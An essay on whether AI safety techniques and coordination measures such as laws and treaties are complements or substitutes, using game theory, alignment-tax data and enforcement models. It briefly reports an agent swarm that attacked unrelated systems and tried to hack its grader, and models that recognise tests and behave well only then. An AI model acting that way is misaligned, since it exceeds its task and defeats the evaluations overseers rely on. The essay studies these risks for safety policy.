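# Technical progress and coordination in reducing AI risk: when each helps, replaces or requires the other

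## Two ways to reduce the risk from AI

People can try to reduce the risk from advanced artificial intelligence in two broad ways. One is to develop better safety techniques, meaning methods for making an AI system behave as intended or for finding out whether it does. The other is coordination, meaning any arrangement (such as a pledge, an industry standard, a law or a treaty) by which developers or states accept limits they would not keep alone. Money, talent and political attention are limited, so it matters how progress on one affects the need for the other. Better techniques might make a law unnecessary, or make it enforceable for the first time. A law might give researchers more time to develop techniques, or it might have to limit the risk without them if the research fails.

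### The risk at issue

General-purpose AI systems write software, answer expert-level science questions and operate computers. Developers train these systems on very large amounts of data rather than programming each ability line by line, and they still poorly understand how the resulting models work internally. The most capable models at any time make up the frontier, and the companies that build them include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

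Two dangers dominate the debate about such systems. Misuse means that a person uses a system to do harm, such as breaking into computers or making a biological weapon. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that more than 100 experts helped to produce, presents firmer evidence for misuse than for loss of control. In one competition an AI agent (a system that acts with little human supervision) identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use AI in their operations. Several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons.

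Bengio and colleagues judged that current AI systems lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control, but their evidence ends in December 2025. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a later incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack into the "grader" that evaluated their performance. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, worries that within six to twelve months a swarm with similar inclinations and greater abilities could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers. That forecast is one executive's judgement, but the incident did happen, and he says milder versions of the behaviour occurred at other companies, including his own.

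### What safety techniques are

In alignment training, developers change the model itself by rewarding or demonstrating the behaviour they want until the model produces it. They hope that the behaviour carries over to situations they did not train for. Interpretability research examines the computations inside a model, so that researchers can learn what it is doing without relying only on its answers. Evaluations test for dangerous abilities (can the model find and exploit a software flaw?) or dangerous tendencies (does it cheat when it appears that nobody is checking?). Safety techniques also include filters against misuse and limits on what a system can reach while it runs.

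Much of this work is finding out how safe a system is rather than making it safer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) devotes one part to risk assessment, with sections on evaluations and on loss of control. Its next part, on developing trustworthy systems, starts with specifying what a system is for and ends with assessing whether the finished system works as specified.

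None of these methods is reliable enough on its own. Bengio and colleagues report that users can still sometimes get harmful output by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. Pre-release tests do not reliably predict how a model will behave after release, and models now more often distinguish tests from real use. Developers therefore combine several safeguards and hope that one catches what another misses.

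### What coordination is

Pledges are the weakest form of coordination. In a statement on the February 2025 Paris AI summit, Anthropic welcomed commitments by over 16 frontier companies to follow safety and security plans, and asked governments to enforce transparency about those plans. Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated such plans in 2025, and describe risk management in the industry as still largely voluntary.

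According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, California and New York now require frontier developers to publish a safety framework, which explains how they evaluate catastrophic risks, and system cards, which describe a model's capabilities and dangers. This is much weaker than requiring them to stop. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, argues for the ability to stop. He thinks companies building a technology that might kill everyone should have to make safety cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use) at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight. He also thinks it should be illegal to proceed until a neutral third party certifies that the system meets clear standards.

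No world government exists to impose these measures on countries, so states would have to rely on treaties and inspection bodies. Carlsmith cites the Chemical Weapons Convention and the International Atomic Energy Agency as existing examples. He is fairly pessimistic about domestic regulation, though less so than about international agreement.

### Why competition makes developers cut corners

Building a system safely usually adds cost, causes delay or reduces performance, which researchers call the "alignment tax". A company that accepts these losses while its rivals do not will tend to fall behind. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei called this delay very substantial in a race where US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models (reposted by StanislavKrym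 in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). The company that waits bears the whole commercial loss, whereas a catastrophe would harm everybody, so each company has reason to do less testing than all of them together would choose.

People often describe this situation as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing, no matter what the other side does. Carlsmith thinks this may be too gloomy, and gives an example of two countries racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The chance of human extinction is 50% if the first country wins and 60% if its rival wins. When the rival is rushing, the first country should rush too, since winning means both a lower risk and a world order it prefers. But if the risk is only 10% when neither country rushes, then rushing against a patient rival adds 40 percentage points of extinction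 risk, which may outweigh the benefits of winning.

The comparison is easier to follow if each outcome has a value: 0 for extinction, 1 for a world order led by one's own country, 0.5 for one led by the rival, and 0.75, midway between 0.5 and 1, for the order that follows if both go slowly. The probabilities are Carlsmith's, while these values are only an illustration.

| | The rival rushes | The rival holds back |
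|---|---|---|
| Rush | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |
| Hold back | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 | 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 |

Each country does best by matching its rival, whether the rival rushes or shows restraint. With these probabilities, that stays true as long as the country values an order led by its rival more than a ninth as much as one it leads itself. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Mutual rushing and mutual restraint are both stable, and which one occurs depends largely on what each side expects of the other. A government that announces that its rival will certainly race may therefore help to cause the race.

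The better result depends on both players believing in the danger. A country that thinks the risk is imaginary will rush whatever its rival does, and won't want an agreement either. Carlsmith says this is worse than a prisoner's dilemma. One careful developer also can't do much alone. A company with a lead can use it to do safety work, but only while the lead lasts. A company that drops out can still publish safety research, but the remaining companies keep creating the risk it wanted to avoid.

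### Where technique and coordination overlap

Somebody also has to find out how dangerous a given system is, and this work belongs to both camps. Carlsmith (2025), in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, makes room for it by naming three "security factors" instead of two:

- Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely. Examples are better control over a system's motivations, and limits on what it could do if it went wrong.
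- Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how much risk a given development carries. It includes tests, forecasts and safety cases.
- Capability restraint is the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it, whether through one company's caution, mutual commitments or government enforcement.

In Carlsmith's model, each developer has a capability frontier, the most powerful system it has built so far, and a safety range, which extends up to the most powerful system it could build safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range. Safety progress extends the range, capability restraint stops the frontier from leaving it, and risk evaluation shows where both are. Carlsmith compares the situation to exploring a dark cave coated with slime that releases poison gas when touched. The explorers can melt the slime harmlessly with a heat lamp (safety progress),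 look around with a weak flashlight (risk evaluation), and stand still until the way is clear (capability restraint).

He calls this a toy model, and it leaves out, among other things, that capability has many dimensions and that safety is a matter of degree. Its treatment of evaluation is still useful. Alignment researchers, for example, need a test that detects whether a model deceives its overseers so they can learn whether their latest training method worked. A regulator needs the same test to decide whether to allow a release, and a company needs it to know when to hold back voluntarily. A model that can recognise the test and behave well during it therefore damages both technical work and regulation.

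Restraint and coordination can occur separately. A company that delays a model on its own initiative shows restraint without coordinating. The publication laws in California and New York are a form of coordination, but by themselves they don't restrain AI development.

Allan Dafoe (2020) wrote in *AI Governance* that safety research and the management of competition are sometimes substitutes, so that progress on either can lower the burden on the other. Sometimes they are complements, and progress on either makes the other more useful. He suggested that a better understanding of the dangers of competition could help safety researchers decide where to concentrate, and that technical advances in verification (ways for one party to check that another is keeping a commitment) could make global coordination easier.

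The brief remark gives no rule for telling which case applies. Dafoe concluded that people should work on all the promising strands and share ideas across them. That was sensible advice for a young field deciding what to study, but it is less useful to a government that must decide whether to fund research, pass a law or halt a training run.

### Why the question became practical in 2026

During 2026, AI systems did a growing share of the work in building AI. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* reports that by August, Anthropic's systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. If better systems help build their successors faster, years of progress could happen in months. Safety researchers and legislators would then have far less time than they had planned on.

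In July, employees of the frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement about this prospect. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, counted 1,134 signers on July 28, and the number later reached 1,171. The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The statement warns that capabilities may accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that society may need the option to buy time. But it says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress." The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools.

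Pacing here means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines it, in terms a regulator could work with, as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed in a given jurisdiction. The July statement calls for the means to pace development but does not ask anyone to begin. It treats technique and governance as joint requirements, which makes them complements in Dafoe's terms. The signatories included some of the people best placed to slow a frontier company down, and they were saying that their companies could not be expected to do it alone.

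Amodei followed in September with a plan in three steps, which he says need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this step at once, without waiting for others.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
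3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible, and take seriously the difficulty of verifying that everyone complies.

When people proposed a slowdown in 2023, Amodei saw little point in it because he could not see what researchers would do with the extra time. Models then were too weak to teach them much about the dangers of strong ones. He believes that current models can teach them a lot, and that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. His case for coordination therefore depends partly on what technical research could achieve in that time.

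The plan drew objections from opposite directions. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China dismissed the American calls for a slowdown as a "Cold War tactic". In November, Amodei (2026) repeated in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a pause would be neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland (2026) answered in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that developers should pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international deal. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expect that reducing the risks that far would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China would allow without an agreement.

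A government that has to choose among these positions faces three practical questions:

- Do better safety techniques make regulation easier to enforce?
- Can regulation stand in for techniques that do not yet exist?
- Should states prohibit further development until those techniques do exist?

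## What it means for them to be complements or substitutes

Each of these questions depends on whether progress on one measure makes the other more or less valuable. Dafoe left open how to tell which to expect. Economists have a test that takes little more than arithmetic, though it is harder to be clear about what the arithmetic measures.

### The test

Technical progress and coordination are complements if stronger coordination lowers the probability of a catastrophe by a larger amount when the available safety techniques are strong than when they are weak. They are substitutes if it lowers that probability by a smaller amount when the techniques are strong.

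Economists developed the test to determine which goods go together. Weinstein (2020), in *Direct Complementarity*, finds it in an 1889 work by Auspitz and Lieben, and in Edgeworth and Pareto. Milgrom and Roberts (1994), in *Complementarities and Systems*, use Edgeworth's version, in which activities are complements if doing more of some raises the returns to doing more of the others. Where the quantities vary smoothly, this means the payoff has a positive mixed second derivative. The payoff here is the chance of safety, 1 − R, so technique and coordination are complements where ∂²R/∂t∂c is negative and substitutes where it is positive.

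Laws and treaties don't vary smoothly, since a country either ratifies a treaty or doesn't. Milgrom and Roberts handle such choices with a property called supermodularity, which requires only a ranking of the options from less to more. When each of two measures is either adopted or not, the two are complements if the chance of safety with both plus the chance with neither is larger than the sum of the chances with each alone.

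The relation is symmetric, so if better techniques make a law more valuable, the law makes better techniques more valuable by the same amount. A research funder and a regulator who agree on the four risks should therefore agree on whether their measures are complements, even if one measure reduces risk far more than the other.

### The same safeguards, combined in two ways

Suppose that technique and coordination fail independently, each with probability 0.5 when weak and 0.2 when strong. These numbers are only meant to illustrate how the failures combine.

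The two measures may back each other up, so that disaster happens only if both fail. For example, developers train a model not to attack other computers, and an industry rule keeps models of that kind off the open internet. In other cases, safety may require both measures to work. For example, a test identifies dangerous models, and a law stops companies from releasing any model that fails it. Nobody would know which models to stop without the test, and a company could still release a dangerous one if there were no law.

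| Technique | Coordination | Backups: risk of disaster | Links: chance of safety | Links: risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Strong | Weak | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Weak | Strong | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Strong | Strong | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 0.36 |

For backups, strong coordination lowers the risk by 0.15 if the technique is weak (from 0.25 to 0.10) but only by 0.06 if the technique is strong (from 0.10 to 0.04), so coordination and the technique are substitutes. For links, strong coordination lowers the risk by 0.15 with a weak technique and by 0.24 with a strong one, so they are complements. Strengthening both backups lowers the risk by 0.21, less than the 0.30 sum of the separate improvements. Strengthening both links lowers it by 0.39, more than the same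 sum.

The failure probabilities are the same in both cases, so nobody can tell from the technique alone whether it complements a law. The same evaluation could complement the rules of a regulator who relies on it to license models, and be a backup for a regulator who already limits what every model can access.

Multiplying the safeguards' failure probabilities is correct only if they fail independently. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) illustrates this with ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if their failures are independent, but one in ten if they always fail together. The paper compares seven alignment techniques against seven failure modes and tentatively concludes that the techniques share many of these failure modes.

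Technique and coordination may also fail for the same reason, such as a model that recognises tests. Suppose the more reliable safeguard fails only when the less reliable one does too, and that equally reliable safeguards fail together. If the safeguards are backups, harm requires both to fail, so the risk is the smaller of the two failure probabilities. Strong coordination then lowers the risk by 0.30 when the technique is weak and by nothing when it is strong. If they are links, either failure is enough for harm, so the risk is the larger of the two probabilities. Strong coordination then lowers the risk by nothing when the technique is weak and by 0.30 when it is strong. With shared failures of this kind, backups are still substitutes and links are still complements, but more strongly so.

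### The answer depends on the scale

In the backup case, strong coordination cuts the risk by 60% whether the technique is weak or strong. Someone comparing proportional reductions would conclude that coordination and the technique don't affect each other's value. The table below gives the effect of strong coordination on three scales.

| Effect of strong coordination | Backups, weak technique | Backups, strong technique | Links, weak technique | Links, strong technique |
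|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in risk, percentage points | 15 | 6 | 15 | 24 |
| Fall in risk, as a proportion | 60% | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| Rise in chance of safety, as a proportion | 20% | 7% | 60% | 60% |

Changing the scale can even reverse the answer. Suppose two strong backups brought the risk down to 0.02 instead of 0.04. Coordination would then lower the risk by 15 percentage points with a weak technique and 8 with a strong one, which makes the two substitutes. As a proportion of the risk, though, the reduction would be 60% with the weak technique and 80% with the strong one, which makes them complements. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they ask whether one factor changes the effect of another. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* notes that if both factors cause the outcome, the effect of one will always vary with the other on at least one of the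 two scales, additive or multiplicative.

Economists have known about this weakness since at least 1915, when, according to Weinstein, Slutsky noticed that relabelling the units of utility can turn complements into substitutes. *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1990) includes a patent race that is supermodular only after taking the logarithm of the payoffs. Hicks and Allen wanted to abandon the test in 1934 because utility has no natural unit. Their objection has less force here because probability does have one, so we can say that a fall from 25% to 10% prevents more expected catastrophes than a fall from 10% to 4%.

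Percentage points are therefore the right measure for deciding whether a treaty is worth its cost. The treaty costs about as much to negotiate and enforce when the risk is 10% as when it is 25%, but it prevents less harm at 10%. Proportions are useful for deciding where to spend money already committed to reducing the risk. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) treats extinction risk as a product of three probabilities: that a catastrophe starts, that it then becomes global, and that it then kills everyone. Halving any of these halves the risk, so the paper recommends asking which one can be halved the most times. By that rule, a strong technique is no reason to neglect coordination, even though the two are substitutes in percentage points.

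Whether two measures are complements can also depend on whether we look at survival or at the hazard, which is the chance that a catastrophe happens in a given month if it hasn't happened already. Suppose the hazard is 2% a month for 50 months, and technical progress and coordination each lower it by 0.6 percentage points, regardless of the other. Their effects on the hazard don't interact. But the chance of getting through all 50 months is 36% with neither, 49% with one and 67% with both. Coordination adds 13 points without technical progress and 18 with it, so the two are complements in their effect on survival.

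Even on an agreed scale, interactions are hard to detect. Nova, Fazia and Bernardinelli (2024), in *Assessing Additive Interactions between Protective Factors Using Relative Risk Reduction*, reanalysed seven clinical trials of statins and blood pressure drugs. The risk of a major cardiovascular event was 4.1% with neither treatment, 3.9% with one alone, 3.3% with the other alone, and 2.7% with both. Together the treatments prevented 4 more events per 1,000 people than the sum of their separate effects, which looks like complementarity. But even with 27,020 participants, the data could not rule out that there was no interaction. Nobody can run such a trial on AI catastrophes, so claims about complements and substitutes in this field rest on arguments about how safeguards fail, or on models built on those arguments.

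The interaction also matters less when the changes are small. If the weak technique's failure probability falls from 0.50 to 0.49, strong coordination as a backup lowers the risk by 14.7 percentage points instead of 15. A commenter on *When causes multiply*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about dividing money between causes, similarly argued that one donor rarely shifts a global risk enough for multiplication to matter, and that diminishing returns usually matter more. This objection is fair for a small foundation but has less force for a government considering a licensing law or a halt to training, because either could change the risk a lot at once.

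### Three claims that people run together

"Better techniques reduce the need for regulation" can mean at least three things: that regulation prevents less harm than it would have before, that weaker regulation is enough to reach the same level of risk, or that legislators will pass fewer laws. Any of these can be true while the others are false.

The test above concerns the value of coordination, while the trade-off concerns how much coordination a fixed target requires. In the links case, a better technique makes coordination more valuable even though the target requires less of it. Suppose a government wants a 40% chance of safety. If the technique works half the time, coordination has to work 80% of the time. If the technique improves to 80%, coordination has to work only half the time. But the improvement also raises the benefit of going from weak coordination (50%) to strong coordination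 (80%) from 15 percentage points to 24. A government that responds by relaxing its rules stays at a 40% chance of safety, while one that keeps its strong rules gets to 64%.

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. Hicks and Robinson introduced it independently in the early 1930s. It describes the curvature of the line connecting all the combinations of inputs that produce the same output (HET Website, *The Elasticity of Substitution*). Stern (2008), in *Elasticities of Substitution and Complementarity*, distinguishes four concepts with similar names that economists have confused. One is how one input affects the other's marginal product, which corresponds to the value claim, and another is this curvature. He argues that no single elasticity is the true one and that the right choice depends on the purpose.

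How far coordination can replace technical progress depends on how the two safeguards combine. If they back each other up, so that either one is enough, perfect coordination would eliminate the risk without any technique. If they form a chain, so that both must work, coordination can't raise the chance of safety above the technique's own success rate. With a technique that works half the time, for example, no law or treaty can raise the chance of safety above 50%.

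How much technical progress and coordination there is depends on what people choose to do. If one planner controlled both and they were complements, anything that made one more attractive would lead the planner to increase both, as Milgrom and Roberts show in their 1994 paper. But researchers, companies and legislatures decide separately, and often for reasons other than the total risk. Better safety techniques may encourage developers to race harder, an effect that some models of AI development are meant to estimate.

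Game theorists call actions "strategic complements" when one player doing more makes it more worthwhile for the others to do more. One example in Milgrom and Roberts's 1990 paper is an arms race, in which extra weapons are worth more to a country the more its enemy has. The term describes the players' incentives, so it can apply even when both countries end up worse off.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) gives an example in which a safety rule reduces safety. One company creates a general-purpose model and another, the specialist, adapts it for a particular use. Each can pay to make the product safer, and they share the revenue. In a simple version with made-up numbers, each unit of safety brings in revenue of 2, split equally, and each company pays the square of the amount of safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 0.5, because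 adding more would cost it more than its share of the extra revenue. The product reaches a safety level of 1.0, and each company makes a profit of 0.75.

Suppose a regulator now requires the specialist, but not the creator, to deliver a safety level of at least 0.9. The creator can stop spending on safety because the specialist has to reach 0.9 anyway. The specialist's profit falls to 0.09, which is still better than leaving the market, and the creator's rises to 0.9. The rule therefore lowers safety from 1.0 to 0.9. If the regulator also requires the creator to add at least 0.5, safety returns to 1.0. Requiring 1.2 from the specialist alone would raise safety to 1.2.

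In the full model, the companies also bargain over revenue and care about performance. Laufer and colleagues find that weak rules on specialists alone backfire under a wide range of conditions, while well-chosen rules on both companies can improve safety and performance together. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), which models a provider and the companies that pay to use its model, finds that strict regulation lowers profits and might slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market. Both models treat safety as something companies buy in known amounts, which poorly describes research with unpredictable outcomes. But they do show that a rule's effect on how much safety work gets done can differ from its effect on what a fixed amount of that work achieves.

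### Three difficult cases

Suppose researchers develop a training method that makes systems much safer but halves their performance, and no company adopts it. Dung and Mai count unwillingness to accept such a loss among the ways a technique can fail. Their example is building only AI systems as capable as those of 2010, which would be safe but unacceptable to many developers. If t measures the techniques that researchers know, raising t achieves nothing in this case until a law or agreement makes companies use the method, so the method and the law are complements. If t instead measures the techniques already in use, it takes adoption for granted and understates the value of the law. So t should measure the techniques available, and R should include the chance that developers don't use them.

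A treaty that nobody can check may be worse than no treaty. If the two racing countries in Carlsmith's example sign one, and the first country keeps it while its rival secretly cheats, the risk of extinction rises from 50% to 60%. If inspectors could detect cheating and both countries therefore complied, the treaty would lower the risk to 10%. Milgrom and Roberts describe the same pattern in business, where companies that copied single Japanese practices without the others often failed, and adopting part of a system could leave a company worse off.

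This complementarity is specific to verification. A better method of alignment training does not reveal a hidden data centre, so a single number t does not show which kind of technique has improved. In *Supermodularity*, slides based on lectures by Milgrom, Yildiz distinguishes activities that make others possible from activities that make others more profitable. Verification can make possible a treaty that the parties would otherwise refuse to sign. Better alignment training can make a treaty more or less valuable, depending on whether it serves as a link or a backup.

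Whether a ban on development complements safety research also depends on how long the ban lasts. Suppose the risk of building a certain system is 25%, and a government bans it for five years. If nobody learns anything in that time, developers face the same 25% when the ban ends, so the ban has only postponed the danger. If research during those years would lower the risk to 10%, the ban reduces the risk by 15 percentage points, provided that developers wouldn't otherwise have waited. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) makes the value of a pause depend on how much of it is spent on safety research and how productive that research is. A temporary ban and research are therefore complements. A permanent ban that everyone obeyed would remove this risk without any research, so a better safety technique would add no further protection.

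## How cheaper safety reduces the need for coordination

Good enough safety techniques could also make coordination unnecessary. If the safest way to build an AI system were also the cheapest, developers would choose it even without a law or treaty. The main argument for treating technique and coordination as substitutes is that each step towards that point reduces the need for coordination.

### Christiano's efficiency gap

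The alignment researcher Paul Christiano makes this argument in *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, an essay on the website Arbital. He measures AI systems by their efficiency and safety. Efficiency compares a system's cost with that of the cheapest system that can do the same task, so a system that costs twice as much is 50% efficient. Safety is the share of the system's output that its user can expect to control, while the rest goes towards other ends.

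In Christiano's simple model, output is proportional to a system's efficiency, and safety is the share of that output the user keeps, so the user gets efficiency times safety. Suppose an unsafe system is fully efficient but leaves its user only 60% of the output. A perfectly safe system that is 50% efficient gives the user less (0.5 against 0.6), so someone who cares only about returns will pick the unsafe one. If the safe system were 90% efficient, that user would prefer it, and nobody would have to forbid the unsafe one. Christiano adds that some people might still choose an unsafe system because they share its goals or are paid by someone who does.

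Even a few such people matter if unsafe systems are much more productive, because their owners can reinvest the returns. Christiano estimates that a tenfold productivity advantage in today's world would multiply relative influence by 30 to 1,000 every decade. The lower figure takes ten times the average rate of economic growth, and the higher one takes ten times the usual return on capital. Rates of 3.8% and 7.7% a year, compounded continuously, roughly reproduce the two figures:

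- e^((0.38 − 0.038) × 10) ≈ 31
- e^((0.77 − 0.077) × 10) ≈ 1,020

If 0.1% of the world's resources initially went into unsafe systems, that share would grow to about 3% after ten years in the first case and to half in the second. By the same arithmetic, a 10% advantage raises relative influence by only 4% to 8% per decade, which leaves plenty of time to respond.

In Christiano's view, society could probably cope if safe AI systems were 10% less efficient than unsafe ones, but probably not if the gap were tenfold. Informal cooperation might be enough for a small gap, since many engineers would rather work on safe projects, which puts unsafe projects at a slight disadvantage. A tenfold gap would need tight controls, and he would be surprised if governments agreed on them, given their record on nuclear disarmament. He therefore expects more benefit from raising the efficiency of safe systems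 from 10% to 90% than from raising it from 1% to 10%, and sees little need to reach 100%.

These are one researcher's guesses about politics, and they don't cover the range between 10% and tenfold. Christiano also allows for an exception, which he considers unlikely. If AI developed so fast that the first project could take over the world in a week, a safe version that took ten weeks might do just as well, as long as no rival was close behind.

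### Paying the alignment tax or reducing it

The efficiency gap is one way to measure the alignment tax. The discussion forum LessWrong has an entry on the term that describes two extremes. With no tax, an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one, so there is no reason to deploy the unaligned one. With the maximum tax, aligning a system removes all of its performance, so the only options are to deploy an unaligned system or none at all.

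Christiano distinguishes between getting the alignment tax paid and reducing it. The EA Forum entry on the tax lists persuading individual developers and helping groups to coordinate as ways to get it paid. Christiano's talk *Current work in AI alignment* (2020) discusses reducing it, either by designing algorithms that are easier to align or by finding ways to align existing algorithms with less loss of performance. Somebody still has to pay whatever part of the tax researchers can't remove.

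Jan Leike, writing when he led OpenAI's safety team, split the alignment tax into lost performance, development costs and delay. According to the summary in *Jan Leike on three kinds of alignment taxes*, he proposed measuring lost performance by the extra compute an aligned model needs to regain its old score. If the model has to answer every question twice and submit the better answer to do that, the tax is 100%. He guessed that aligning InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that followed instructions, cost 5% to 20% as much as developing GPT-3, the model it was built on. Most of that cost didn't depend on the model's size, so it would be a smaller share of the cost of a bigger model.

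### Why a smaller gap makes a rule easier to enforce

Suppose a law requires developers to use the safe method and penalises those who don't. A developer who weighs only the costs will comply if

g ≤ w + p × F

Here g is the extra cost of building safely, w is what the developer would willingly pay for safety, p is the probability that inspectors detect a violation, and F is the penalty. All except p are shares of the project's value. The table uses w = 5% and F = 50%.

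| Cost gap | Detection probability needed | What the developer does if inspectors detect 30% of violations |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | Builds safely with or without the law |
| 10% | 10% | Builds safely only because of the law |
| 20% | 30% | Builds safely only because of the law |
| 40% | 70% | Builds unsafely despite the law |
| 60% | Impossible (110%) | Builds unsafely despite the law |

If researchers cut the gap from 40% to 10%, inspectors need to catch only 10% of violations instead of 70%, so the law becomes much easier to enforce without better inspection. With a gap of 60%, even catching every violation isn't enough, because the penalty and the developer's willingness to pay add up to only 55%. A heavier penalty would raise this limit until the developer could no longer pay it.

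As safety gets cheaper, the enforcement needed falls steadily, but the value of a given law rises and then falls. With a 30% chance of detection, the law achieves nothing when the gap is 40%. Cutting the gap to 20% makes the law effective, so technical progress and coordination are complements over that range. They become substitutes as the gap shrinks further, because at 5% the law is unnecessary. Real developers differ in what they will pay for safety, which would make these changes more gradual. The argument for substitution is still strongest where safety is already fairly cheap.

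Engineers measure the burden of safety in compute or test scores, but how much it reduces a project's value depends on the competition. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models a race in which each developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance. If one of two equal rivals gives up 10% of its performance, its chance of winning falls from 50% to about 47%. It would fall to zero if the better system always won.

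### How the safety tax changes the effect of compute prices

Jensen and colleagues built this model to find out how the price of compute affects safety. Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety:

- performance = B × (compute spent on performance)^β
- safety = A × (compute spent on safety)^α × performance^(−θ)

A and B measure how productive the developer is, while α and β measure how strongly safety and performance respond to more compute. The higher the safety tax, θ, the more safety falls when performance rises. Safety here means the odds of avoiding a disaster, so a developer with a safety of 4 has an 80% chance of not causing one.

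For identical developers, they find that more expensive compute makes a disaster less likely if and only if the tax, θ, is greater than α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the threshold is 1, and cheaper compute leads each developer to double its compute for both purposes. Safety is then multiplied by 2^(0.5 − 0.5θ), so it rises by 19% if θ is 0.5 and falls by 16% if θ is 1.5.

In this model, a government levy on chips would lower the risk while the safety tax was high. If a new technique then brought θ below the threshold, the levy would become unnecessary and would raise the risk, because developers would cut back on safety work as well as performance.

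Subsidies have less obvious effects, which depend on their size. A large enough subsidy to one developer can make the risk of disaster arbitrarily small, because its rivals can hardly compete and it can afford to spend heavily on safety. This resembles Christiano's exception for a project with a large lead. But a smaller subsidy can increase the risk, even if the recipient is somewhat more careful than its rivals. The result for large subsidies assumes that the winner's prize is fixed, so that the leader gains nothing by improving performance further once no rival can catch up.

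Jensen and colleagues checked these results by solving the model for many combinations of parameter values, which is weaker than a proof. Developers in the model choose once, know each other's abilities and can't leave the race. The researchers also had much less evidence on how compute affects safety than on how it affects performance. So the model is more useful for showing that the size of the tax matters than for predicting the effect of a particular tax.

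### What safety measures have cost

Measurements of the added cost of safety from 2025 and 2026 range from almost nothing to a factor of 1,000. Filters against misuse are at the low end. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes filters that block requests for help with dangerous weapons, among other things. The first version added 23.7% to the compute needed to run a model, and its successor adds about 1%. The saving comes mostly from checking in two stages. A probe that uses very little compute monitors the model's internal activity during every exchange, and only suspicious exchanges go to a classifier that uses more.

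Monitoring what models do is still more expensive. In August 2026 OpenAI said its new safety monitoring used about 20% extra compute (Constantin, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, 2026). Some of the expense of monitoring comes from choosing models that are easier to monitor. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) examined how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. A smaller model that reasons for longer can roughly match a larger one and is easier to monitor, but it uses more compute, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax".

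Safety training can reduce a model's reasoning ability much more, though the amount depends heavily on the method. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, trained a reasoning model to refuse harmful requests using two sets of examples. Those in DirectRefusal contain a short, fixed line of thought followed by a refusal, while those in SafeChain contain long chains of reasoning. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, later trained a smaller model on DirectRefusal, both with the original examples and with versions the model had first rewritten in its own words.

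| Experiment | Reasoning accuracy before | Reasoning accuracy after | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, SafeChain | 63.4% | 56.3% | 60.4% | 30.8% |
| Huang and colleagues, DirectRefusal | 63.4% | 32.5% | 60.4% | 0.8% |
| Xie and colleagues, DirectRefusal | 57.8% | 18.5% | 55.1% | 1.2% |
| Xie and colleagues, DirectRefusal rewritten | 57.8% | 48.7% | 55.1% | 1.9% |

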